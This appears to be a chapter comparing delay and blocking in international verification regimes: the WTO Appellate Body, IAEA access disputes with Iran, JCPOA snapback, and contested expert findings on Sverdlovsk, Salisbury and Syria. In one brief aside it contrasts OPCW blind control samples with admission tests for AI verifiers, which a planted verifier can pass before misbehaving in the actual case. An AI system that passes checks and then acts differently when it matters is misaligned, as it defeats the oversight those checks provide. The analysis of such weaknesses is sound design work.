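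The Understanding already has such a rule for panels, since the Director-General can choose the panellists when the parties don't agree. Extending the rule to the Appellate Body would have prevented the present impasse, though it would have given one official great influence over a permanent court. The same concern led the Soviet Union to reject a single administrator for nuclear inspections. The WTO's founding agreement generally allows members to vote when consensus fails, but the Understanding specifically requires consensus for the Dispute Settlement Body's decisions. Governments that declined to outvote Washington over a patent procedure are also unlikely to do so over the Appellate Body.

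A simpler repair would be a default rule that a panel's report takes effect if nobody decides the appeal in time. This would remove the reward for appealing to a body without judges, but would give other parties a reason to keep the seats empty. A government that usually wins before panels could block appointments to make its victories final. A losing government with a good legal argument would then have no one to hear its appeal. The rule would therefore need to come with a way to fill the seats, or with an arbitrator to whom either party could turn.

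## Iran: access disputes and the automatic return of UN sanctions

Delay matters more in nuclear inspections than in trade disputes because a site can be altered before inspectors arrive. Iran twice kept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) away from a suspected site while workers altered it. The 2015 nuclear deal set time limits to prevent a repeat and added a penalty that Iran's friends on the UN Security Council could not veto.

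### Kalaye Electric and Parchin

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium lightly for power stations or to about 90% for bombs. Early in 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the workshop had made components but had never handled nuclear material. The agency wanted to check by wiping surfaces for uranium particles, which can survive ordinary cleaning. Iran allowed a limited visit in March, opened the whole workshop in May, refused sampling in June and allowed it in August. By then, the agency reported, the premises had been considerably modified.

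After six months of delay, the samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It blamed the highly enriched particles on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and the IAEA later found that this explanation fitted most of them.

At Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran, the delay was much longer. In 2011 the IAEA published information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosive tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Early in 2012 the agency asked to see the building thought to house it. Iran refused, pointing out that inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing, but those visits were to other buildings. Satellite images then showed water running from the suspected building, demolished structures, scraped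 soil and, later, fresh asphalt.

Iranian technicians collected samples under the agency's monitoring in September 2015, some 43 months after the request. The agency's report that December described two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The results did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals. The agency added that the work on the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Explosives tests may leave little uranium even without a clean-up, so the delay may not be the only reason for the poor result, but nobody can now say how much the clean-up removed.

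Iran caused both delays without a friendly verifier, by withholding evidence from the IAEA, the only verifier. The agency's existing powers did not help much. Its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires only 24 hours' notice of a visit but sets no deadline for resolving the dispute if the state says it cannot let them in. Referral to the Security Council was also slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in February 2006, after more than three years of investigation.

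### The 24-day access procedure

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A Joint Commission of all the participants (Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union) handled disputes. The deal's first annex set out what would happen if the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site.

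| Step | Time allowed | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA explains its concern and Iran answers | No limit | Nobody |
| The IAEA requests access, and Iran may offer another way to settle the concern | 14 days | Iran and the IAEA |
| The Joint Commission advises on the "necessary means" | 7 days | All eight members, or any five |
| Iran carries out those means | 3 days | Nobody |

The 24 days run from the request for access. A reader's letter in The Washington Times (2015) objected that the exchange before that request has no time limit, so a real case could last months. That reading of the text is correct, but the IAEA decides when it has heard enough and could keep the exchange short.

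The voting rule matters more than the number of days, because a single dissent could not stop an inspection. The commission normally decided by consensus, with one vote for each participant, according to the text published by EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Decisions on access needed only five votes out of eight, so the United States, the three European states and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American research institute, observed that the commission could only "advise". If Iran ignored the advice, however, another participant could start the procedure that led to sanctions.

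When the United States left the deal in 2018, only four of those five votes remained. Read literally, the rule then required the support of at least one of Iran, Russia or China. The drafters had set the number of votes to suit the original members and had not provided for a change in membership.

Whether 24 days would have been short enough depends on the activity. At Kalaye, inspectors found uranium even after six months of alterations. But in three weeks Iran could probably empty a room where engineers had tested detonators or electronics without uranium, and inspectors might find nothing to sample.

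The commission appears never to have voted on access. Only the IAEA could start the procedure, and no government could demand an inspection on its own, as INSS, an Israeli research institute, pointed out. When Iran refused the agency access to two sites in January 2020, the agency relied on its ordinary powers. Inspectors reached the sites in late August and September, about seven months later, and found particles of processed uranium at both.

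### How snapback reversed the veto

The deal also addressed delay in penalizing violations. Substantive decisions by the 15-member Security Council need nine votes and fail if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. If Iran broke the deal after the Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed a resolution to restore them.

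The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, made the return of sanctions the default once a participant notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If it adopted no such resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, and no other member could veto their return. This rule, known as snapback, resembles negative consensus in trade law in that a complainant can insist on the result, though under snapback the complainant or an ally must hold a veto.

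The deal put an earlier stage before the notification, and the two together could last 65 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days |
| 15 | The dispute can go to foreign ministers, to a three-member advisory board, or to both, for 15 days |
| 30 | The commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion |
| 35 | If still dissatisfied, the complainant can notify the Security Council |
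| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue relief, the Council's president must do so |
| 65 | At the following midnight, Greenwich Mean Time, sanctions return unless the Council has voted to continue relief |

Each disputing side would have named one member of the advisory board, with an independent third, as in the 1947 peace-treaty commissions. But an empty seat or a planted member could not have stalled the process, because the board's opinion was not binding and the deadlines still applied. The commission and the ministers could extend their time only by consensus, so the complainant could block any extension. Including the access procedure, a determined complainant could get from a request for inspection to renewed sanctions in 89 days, about three times as long as the illustrative training run calculated earlier.

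Snapback required only one participant's belief, with no finding by the IAEA or anyone else, so the accuser in effect also decided the case. The safeguards against a false accusation were diplomatic. The complainant could withdraw its notice within the 30 days if the problem was solved. The resolution exempted contracts signed before sanctions returned, as long as they had been consistent with the deal. It also recorded Iran's warning that it would stop carrying out the deal if sanctions returned, which gave any accuser a strong reason to hesitate, whether the accusation was true or false.

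### From January 2020 to September 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits step by step. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) complained to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. The commission extended the talks on 23 January, then indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. This stage was supposed to last 35 days, but it had still produced no notification 2,053 days after the complaint.

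The E3 could have ended this delay at any time, so Iran did not arrange it. They probably held back because snapback would have destroyed the agreement they were trying to save, and talks on reviving it took place in 2021 and 2022. Snapback also restores every sanction at once, which makes it difficult to use against a partial breach. Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far above the permitted 3.67%, and by 2025 it held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, according to the E3. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before anyone had successfully used snapback.

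The United States had tried once, in August 2020, to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions. *Iran* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, recounts that other Council members widely dismissed the Trump administration's notification because the United States was no longer a participant in the nuclear deal. Washington announced that September that the sanctions were back, but hardly anyone accepted that the trigger was valid, so the UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions machinery and nearly all governments carried on as before.

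Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, a date fixed ten years earlier. If nobody had triggered snapback by then, the sanctions would have ended permanently. The E3 wanted to finish the process even earlier, before October, because Russia, Iran's ally, would hold the Council's presidency that month.

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August and offered to extend the resolution if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming cooperation. The agreement had no deadlines, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended. The E3 judged it insufficient.

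South Korea, as president of the Council, had proposed the required resolution on 8 September. On 19 September the resolution received four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. It was five votes short of the nine it needed, so no permanent member had to use its veto.

Russia and China proposed their own six-month extension of the deal and the resolution, until 18 April 2026. An early Russian draft would also have suspended any substantive Council discussion of the matter during those months, which would have prevented the E3 from triggering snapback, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Russia and China dropped that clause after objections. They said they wanted time for diplomacy, and the E3 had offered an extension too, so wanting more time was not in itself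 a sign of bad faith. But the Russian and Chinese proposal required nothing of Iran. It failed on 26 September, with every member voting as before.

The sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, the evening of 27 September in New York. The UN Secretariat restored the sanctions committee's website and its list of sanctioned people and companies.

### The dispute over the trigger

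Russia and China could not use a vote to stop snapback from restoring the sanctions, so they argued that it had never taken effect. On 2 September 2025 they and Iran had written to the Council that the E3's notification was "null and void". They said the E3 had lost the right to use snapback by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping national sanctions that they should have lifted. They also said the E3 had not exhausted the earlier stages of the dispute procedure. If the notification was void, Resolution 2231 ended on schedule on 18 October 2025, along with every sanction it had suspended and the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue.

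The American attempt to use snapback in 2020 gives the argument about standing some support, because most of the Council agreed then that a state could lose the right to use it. But the United States had formally left the deal, and the E3 had not. France told the Council that it had never violated its obligations (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). Nothing in the resolution makes a participant's right to use snapback depend on its own conduct. If it did, an accused government could answer almost any complaint with one of its own, and somebody would have to judge both before the countdown to sanctions could start.

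The British representative replied to the objection about skipped stages that the resolution requires only a participant's notification (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The resolution's wording supports her, because it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure first. Her case is weaker under the deal itself, where the complainant is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure, although the E3 could point to the 2020 complaint and years of talks since.

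Accepting the Russian objection would also have left the E3 too little time to complete the process. The 65 days for a new complaint made on 28 August would have ended on 1 November, two weeks after the resolution expired. To finish in time, the E3 would have had to begin by 14 August.

Resolution 2231 also addresses the claim that everything ended on 18 October. Under its ninth paragraph, the scheduled expiry does not happen if snapback has already restored the old sanctions. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the notification was valid, and the wording favors the E3. But the resolution does not say who decides that question, so each side continues to apply its own answer.

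Most governments and UN officials have sided with the E3. Russia calls the Secretariat's position erroneous and unlawful (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). As late as 2 December 2026, Iran's mission wrote to the Secretary-General that he had no mandate to issue another report on resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

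### The committee and the expert panel

Snapback revived the sanctions "in the same manner as they applied before", so it also revived the Security Council committee that administers them, named after Resolution 1737 of 2006, and the panel of experts that investigates violations. Both depend on decisions that Russia and China can block. As the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran expert at a Washington research institute, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether the Americans and Europeans could recreate the panel.

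| What was needed | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the sanctions | Automatic unless the Council votes for relief | Returned September 2025 |
| Council meetings on the committee's work | Nine votes, no veto | Held, by 11 votes to 2 |
| Exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets | Granted unless a committee member objects | 13 requests by June 2026, no objections |
| A committee chair | Agreement of the whole Council | None as of September 2026 |
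| The committee's report every 90 days | Blocked if any member objects | Blocked |
| Members of the expert panel | Agreement of the whole committee | Eight candidates rejected |
| The panel's mandate beyond its first year | Council resolution, subject to veto | Vetoed September 2026 |

The western members tried to work around the missing chair. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the United States, as president of the Council in March 2026, took on the chair's functions and circulated a draft report, but Russia and China objected. Colombia tried again in June with the same result. The Council still held both meetings, because its agenda is a procedural matter that no permanent member can veto, but it had no report to discuss.

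In practice, the same rule let the committee loosen the sanctions but not record a breach of them. Russia and China answered each of the 13 exemption requests with a letter saying that they did not recognise the committee, but they did not object, so the requests went through. A formal objection might have implied that the committee existed, and it would also have kept Iranian money frozen.

Because the Council could not agree on whether the Iran committee existed, it could not agree on chairs for any of its committees for 2026 and repeatedly failed to adopt its monthly programme of work on time, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Pakistan suggested handling the Iran committee separately so that the other committees' chairs could be appointed.

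The committee has no fixed term, but the panel does (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). On 17 September 2026 an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year got 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had never sat, because the Council could not agree on its members (Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The veto still left the western states worse off, because a compromise over names could no longer start the panel's work without a new resolution that Russia and China would let pass.

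Russia's ambassador said the text had no legal basis, which follows from his government's view that snapback never occurred. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China wanted to stop investigations that would implicate them. The United States says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and the panel would have examined such transfers. Russia and China therefore had an interest in the veto whatever their legal views.

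Russia's record on other sanctions suggests that the legal argument was not its only reason. In March 2024 it vetoed the mandate of the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, as the British ambassador recalled after the vote (The National). Those sanctions had not been restored through snapback, so a dispute over whether snapback was validly triggered cannot explain that veto. But Russia and China stated their legal objection before the sanctions on Iran returned and have not changed it since. Like the American objections to the WTO's Appellate Body, their argument may be both sincere and convenient. No private instructions like those from Korea have come to light.

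On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the UN General Assembly that Washington would set up an independent multilateral panel outside the Council (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could form a team modeled on the one that replaced the North Korea panel, according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. It would not need Russian or Chinese consent, but the accusers would choose its members, so its findings would have less authority with governments that doubt them. The International Court of Justice saw the same weakness in a two-member commission. In June Liberia had proposed temporary reporting by the UN Secretariat, which would be closer to a neutral substitute. Russia would be unlikely to accept the Secretariat's reports, because it already rejects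 the Secretariat's view of the law.

### What the returned sanctions could not do

The default rule worked as designed. It restored the sanctions in 30 days against the will of two permanent members, and it required those who wanted relief to find nine votes. The panel's end did not affect the sanctions, as the British government stressed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. In November 2026 the G7 group of large democracies repeated that its members would implement the sanctions (Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026)). The practical gain is harder to measure, because American sanctions had been deterring companies from trading with Iran since 2018, and the two large powers best placed to ignore the UN measures say that they are not bound by them.

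The rule had no effect on access, the issue that had started the dispute in 2003. After the bombing of June 2025, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in November 2025 Iran declared the September agreement with the agency void. It is unclear whether the return of sanctions harmed the agency's work much, because an agreement without deadlines might have achieved nothing. But by then the E3 had already used their strongest threat.

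Israel and the United States began another war in February 2026, which made inspections harder still. Since then, according to a statement by the United States and the E3, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Its last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections would depend on an end to attacks and threats. The four western governments answered that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy" (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*).

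Iran's safety argument is stronger than its reasons for refusing access to Parchin, because these sites have been bombed. But it does not explain why Iran has also given the agency no information about the stockpile, which it could do without letting inspectors in.

Russia and China could not stop the IAEA from reaching a finding, because its 35-member board can decide by vote. On 10 September 2026 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations and asked the agency's head to report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly, its first such referral in 20 years. The Council had already restored its old sanctions, and Russia or China could veto any new measure.

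## Rival expert explanations: Sverdlovsk, Salisbury and Syria

A government that cannot block a finding, as Russia and China could not on the IAEA's board, can still dispute it by offering experts and evidence for a different account of the same facts. It does not have to win the argument, because other governments can treat the case as open and put off acting if enough independent scientists think its account might be true.

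### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and its spores can infect people through the skin, the gut or the lungs. The lung form is rare in nature and is the one a weapon would cause. Sverdlovsk had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. If enough spores to kill dozens had escaped from it, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

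Emigrants soon brought reports of an accident to the West. Meselson recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the United States asked Moscow about the outbreak in March 1980, and that the Soviet government blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals. On 24 March the Soviet news agency TASS published an angry denial called "A Germ of Lying", according to the National Security Archive, an American institute that collects declassified documents. Moscow also called the outbreak an internal health matter on which the convention gave it no duty to consult.

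Parts of the explanation were true. Anthrax was endemic in the region, livestock south of the city died of it that spring, and people occasionally catch it from meat. American analysts rejected the story quickly, but in 1981 their government damaged its own credibility on the subject by accusing Soviet-backed forces in south-east Asia of spraying a poison known as "yellow rain". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, helped to show that the samples were bee droppings, so he had good reason not to trust the American government's claims about Sverdlovsk.

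Meselson repeatedly asked to investigate in Sverdlovsk. In his notes, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, Meselson (1986) describes asking the head of the Pugwash Conferences, a forum for scientists from both blocs, to renew an earlier request on his behalf. The Soviet authorities let him meet doctors in Moscow but would not let him go to Sverdlovsk to investigate. In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented their explanation in the United States, with meetings planned at the National Academy of Sciences, Johns Hopkins and Harvard, as an American intelligence officer noted at the time (Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*). They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. They showed autopsy photographs and attributed the infection to contaminated cattle feed.

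Meselson judged this account plausible, and his opinion carried weight because he was independent of both governments. The timing of the cases seemed to support it, since people had kept falling ill for about six weeks and many specialists expected a single cloud of spores to make people ill within days. The Soviet Union had obtained his sincere dissent by controlling which patients, records and pictures he saw.

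In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Independent evidence then came from two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, who had kept tissue and notes from their autopsies even though the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records. In 42 cases they found bleeding and inflammation around the lymph nodes of the chest, where inhaled spores germinate. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported these findings as evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

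The remaining evidence was a map of where the victims had lived and worked, which Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) made for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* by interviewing survivors and families. Most victims had been in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would instead have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it. Olga Yampolskaya, a co-author, was a doctor who had treated patients in 1979.

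The long run of cases also turned out to fit an airborne release, because spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they germinate. Russian critics have since objected that the wind hardly ever blew from the north that April. If there was one release, however, a rare wind helps identify the day, which Meselson and colleagues put at 2 April.

| Event | Time since the Soviet denial of 24 March 1980 |
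|---|---|
| Soviet physicians present their case in the United States | 8 years |
| A senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme defects to Britain | 9 years 7 months |
| Yeltsin blames the military | 12 years 2 months |
| Pathologists publish the autopsy evidence | 13 years |
| Meselson and colleagues publish the map | 14 years 8 months |

At least 12 years therefore passed before a Russian leader contradicted the Soviet story, and nearly 15 before scientists disproved it in print. Secrecy caused much of this delay, and a Soviet veto would have stopped the Security Council from acting even on good evidence. But the meat explanation gave people outside the Soviet Union a respectable reason to doubt the charge while Moscow was building what the National Security Archive calls a massive research organisation for germ warfare.

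### Salisbury and the control sample

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, to check this. OPCW staff collected their own samples and sent them to four laboratories, and on 12 April the organisation confirmed the British identification but did not say who was responsible.

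Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found BZ, an agent that incapacitates people but seldom kills them. RFE/RL reported that he cited a laboratory report of 27 March and said that the United States and Britain could have BZ in their arsenals but that Russia had never developed it. Russia had obtained the report secretly, according to *Denying the Obvious*, a book by the British journalist Brian Whitaker, who runs the al-bab website. Lavrov called the condition of the nerve agent suspicious but acknowledged that the laboratory had found it, so the report he was quoting agreed with the British finding.

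The OPCW answered on 18 April. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü explained that the laboratories had found a precursor of BZ, known as 3Q, in a control sample that the OPCW itself had prepared. Two laboratories had reported it correctly. The precursor had nothing to do with the samples collected in Salisbury.

The OPCW tests its laboratories in two ways. To qualify, a national laboratory must do well in regular proficiency tests, which give it about two weeks to identify undisclosed chemicals that another laboratory has added to samples. It loses marks for missing a chemical and fails if it reports one that is not there. In a real case, the OPCW sends control samples along with the genuine ones. Some contain a chosen chemical and others contain nothing relevant, and the laboratory does not know which are which. If it finds the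 chemical only where the OPCW put it, its instruments were working that day and it had not mixed up or contaminated the vials.

A laboratory that wanted to give a false answer about Salisbury could not safely do so, because any sample it falsified might be a control. This arrangement is therefore stronger than the kind of admission test proposed earlier for AI verifiers, which a planted verifier can pass and then misbehave in the actual case. The best controls are chemicals unlikely to turn up at the scene, but these also look the most startling to someone who reads the laboratory's report without the OPCW's list of what it put in each vial.

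Lavrov may have misunderstood the document for that reason. But Russia has its own OPCW-designated laboratories, so its chemists could have told him about control samples before he spoke. The claim also benefited from the organisation's secrecy. According to The Trench, the Spiez laboratory's spokesman told journalists that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. Only the OPCW could answer, and it did not normally reply in public to governments' statements.

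Üzümcü's explanation also required some trust. He said that the full report, which the OPCW had sent to all member governments at Britain's request, reflected the findings on 3Q, but the public could see only a summary. The OPCW did not give governments the laboratories' complete analyses either, because these might identify who had done the work. Still, Üzümcü replied within four days, and the Russian state news agency TASS carried his reply the same afternoon. The claim about BZ was one of many. The UK government counted more than 24 contradictory explanations from Russia, including suggestions that Sweden, the United States or Britain itself was behind the attack. The count comes from Russia's accuser, but the explanations it lists cannot all be true.

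### Naming the culprits in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention was mainly a treaty for destroying stockpiles, and the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a separate body, the UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on three places and Islamic State for an attack with sulphur mustard. On 26 October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Its evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched those in the stock of ingredients Syria had handed over for destruction.

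Russia, the Syrian government's ally, offered its own expert account, arguing that the crater fitted an explosive device on the ground better than a bomb from an aircraft. Its officials also said that the investigators should have visited Khan Shaykhun, which rebels held, and criticised the handling of samples that had passed through third parties. These objections had some basis. The investigators had not gone to the town, for safety reasons, and their own report recorded that hospitals had logged dozens of patients before the apparent time of the attack. The investigators could not say whether this reflected staging or bad record-keeping in an emergency, but they did not think it outweighed the rest of the evidence.

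The mechanism needed the Council's approval to continue, so Russia could veto its renewal. It did so on 24 October 2017, two days before the report came out, saying that the Council should read the findings first. After the report was published, Russia vetoed an American draft on 16 November and a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension the next day. A Russian alternative, which would have required the investigators to redo their work on Khan Shaykhun, got four votes, and the mandate expired. Russia had also vetoed two earlier drafts that year, one on sanctions and one on the Khan Shaykhun attack, bringing its 2017 vetoes of resolutions on chemical weapons in Syria to five.

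Russia's wish to read the report first was reasonable. Its veto of the 30-day extension is harder to defend, because another month would have done it little harm and left time to negotiate the changes in method it said it wanted.

Supporters of attribution took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds, to have its staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and Syria called the new Investigation and Identification Team illegal, arguing that only the Security Council could assign responsibility. The convention does not name such a team, but it already requires inspectors investigating an alleged use to report any impurities or other evidence that might reveal where a weapon came from.

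The team issued its first report in April 2020, almost 29 months after the old mechanism closed. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation a year later and restored them on 9 July 2026, after a new Syrian government began to cooperate (Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). By January 2026 the team had identified the perpetrators in seven cases (Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*). The latest was a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier (The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026)).

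### Dissent inside the OPCW over Douma

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government sites in response. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the attack. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. Two OPCW inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, disputed how their colleagues had reached this conclusion.

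Henderson's objection concerned two gas cylinders. One lay on a bed, apparently after crashing through a roof, and the other sat on a balcony above a hole in the concrete. He judged that somebody had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. His paper, dated 27 February 2019, appeared on the website of a group of British academics that May.

Whelan, a chemist and the main author of the mission's first draft report, had two scientific complaints. In June 2018 he and colleagues had consulted German military toxicologists, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The victims had apparently collapsed at once in the middle of rooms, without trying to escape, and had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. The final report mentioned neither the consultation nor the toxicologists' opinion. Whelan (2026) says it also omitted that certain chlorinated chemicals were no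 more abundant at the site than in the natural environment. He maintains that his complaint was about the conduct of the investigation, not about whether a chemical attack had taken place.

The OPCW replied that the two men had seen only part of the evidence. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) states that Henderson, whom it calls Inspector A, had given the mission minor support but was not a member of it. He had carried out his study against the team leader's instructions and had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy whom the mission consulted late in 2018. Whelan, Inspector B, had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published interim report, then left in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. The Courage Foundation,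 which supported the dissenters, objected that later work could not excuse earlier irregularities and had not resolved the scientific questions in the first draft.

The OPCW's answer on the cylinders is fairly strong. The attribution team spent two years on Douma and tested several theories, including that rebels had planted the cylinders and the bodies, but could not substantiate them (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*). In January 2023 the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and its head presented the report to the Security Council on 7 February (Oñate (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*).

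The OPCW's answer on the toxicology is weaker. The attribution team consulted another toxicologist, who thought the symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté (2026), a journalist at The Grayzone, which has campaigned for the dissenters, objects that this expert assessed selected witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. The fact-finding mission had said that it could not tie the symptoms to a specific chemical without samples from the dead. That caution partly answers Whelan's point, but readers of the final report could not know that experts the mission had consulted had gone further. The OPCW could have summarised their opinion without naming them and explained why it preferred other evidence.

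The OPCW also handled Whelan badly. By his account, two letters to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, went unanswered until June 2019, when Arias reminded him of his duty of secrecy. OPCW documents that Whelan obtained through his legal case contain an instruction to staff not to engage with him. The tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment disputes at international bodies, set aside the sanctions against him because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. It awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had asked for €350,000, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). In *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a podcast page on Whelan's side, Almassian accepts that the judges did not rule on the evidence about Douma.

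No public evidence shows that Russia or Syria arranged the dissent, but they certainly used it. On 26 April 2019, a little over two weeks before Henderson's paper became public, Russia sent the OPCW a nine-page critique of the Douma report. Its points about the cylinders closely resembled Henderson's, which al-bab takes as a sign that Russia already had the paper. Russian engineers could also have reached similar conclusions from the same photographs. Arias had heard in March that an internal document might have left the building, but the OPCW's investigators found insufficient evidence that either inspector had sent it to the website. A year later, Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW put formal questions about the leak inquiry in a *Note Verbal* (2020) and asked the organisation to publish them.

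The two objectors could not directly delay a report, because the fact-finding mission did not need unanimity among its members, let alone the agreement of people who had left. But they gave Russia an argument it could attribute to an inspector, which was more useful than anything Russian officials could write themselves.

Evidence found since President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024 bears more on Syria's general credibility than on Douma. In May 2026 the new authorities found 54 aerial bombs and 25 ground-launched munitions of types that they say Assad's forces used in sarin attacks in 2017 and 2013 (SANA's *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر*). The new government has an interest in making such claims, but the OPCW confirmed that undeclared chemical weapons had been found. The find contradicts Assad's assurance that he had given up all his chemical weapons, but sarin bombs are little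 evidence about the chlorine cylinders at Douma.

### Signs of an arranged dissent

How long a false or doubtful explanation lasted depended mostly on who held the decisive evidence. The OPCW had made the Salisbury control sample itself, so it could expose the error in four days. The Soviet Union controlled Sverdlovsk and held the victims' addresses and tissue, and it maintained its story for more than a decade. The OPCW received no samples from the dead in Douma, which might have settled the toxicological dispute as the hidden tissue did in Sverdlovsk.

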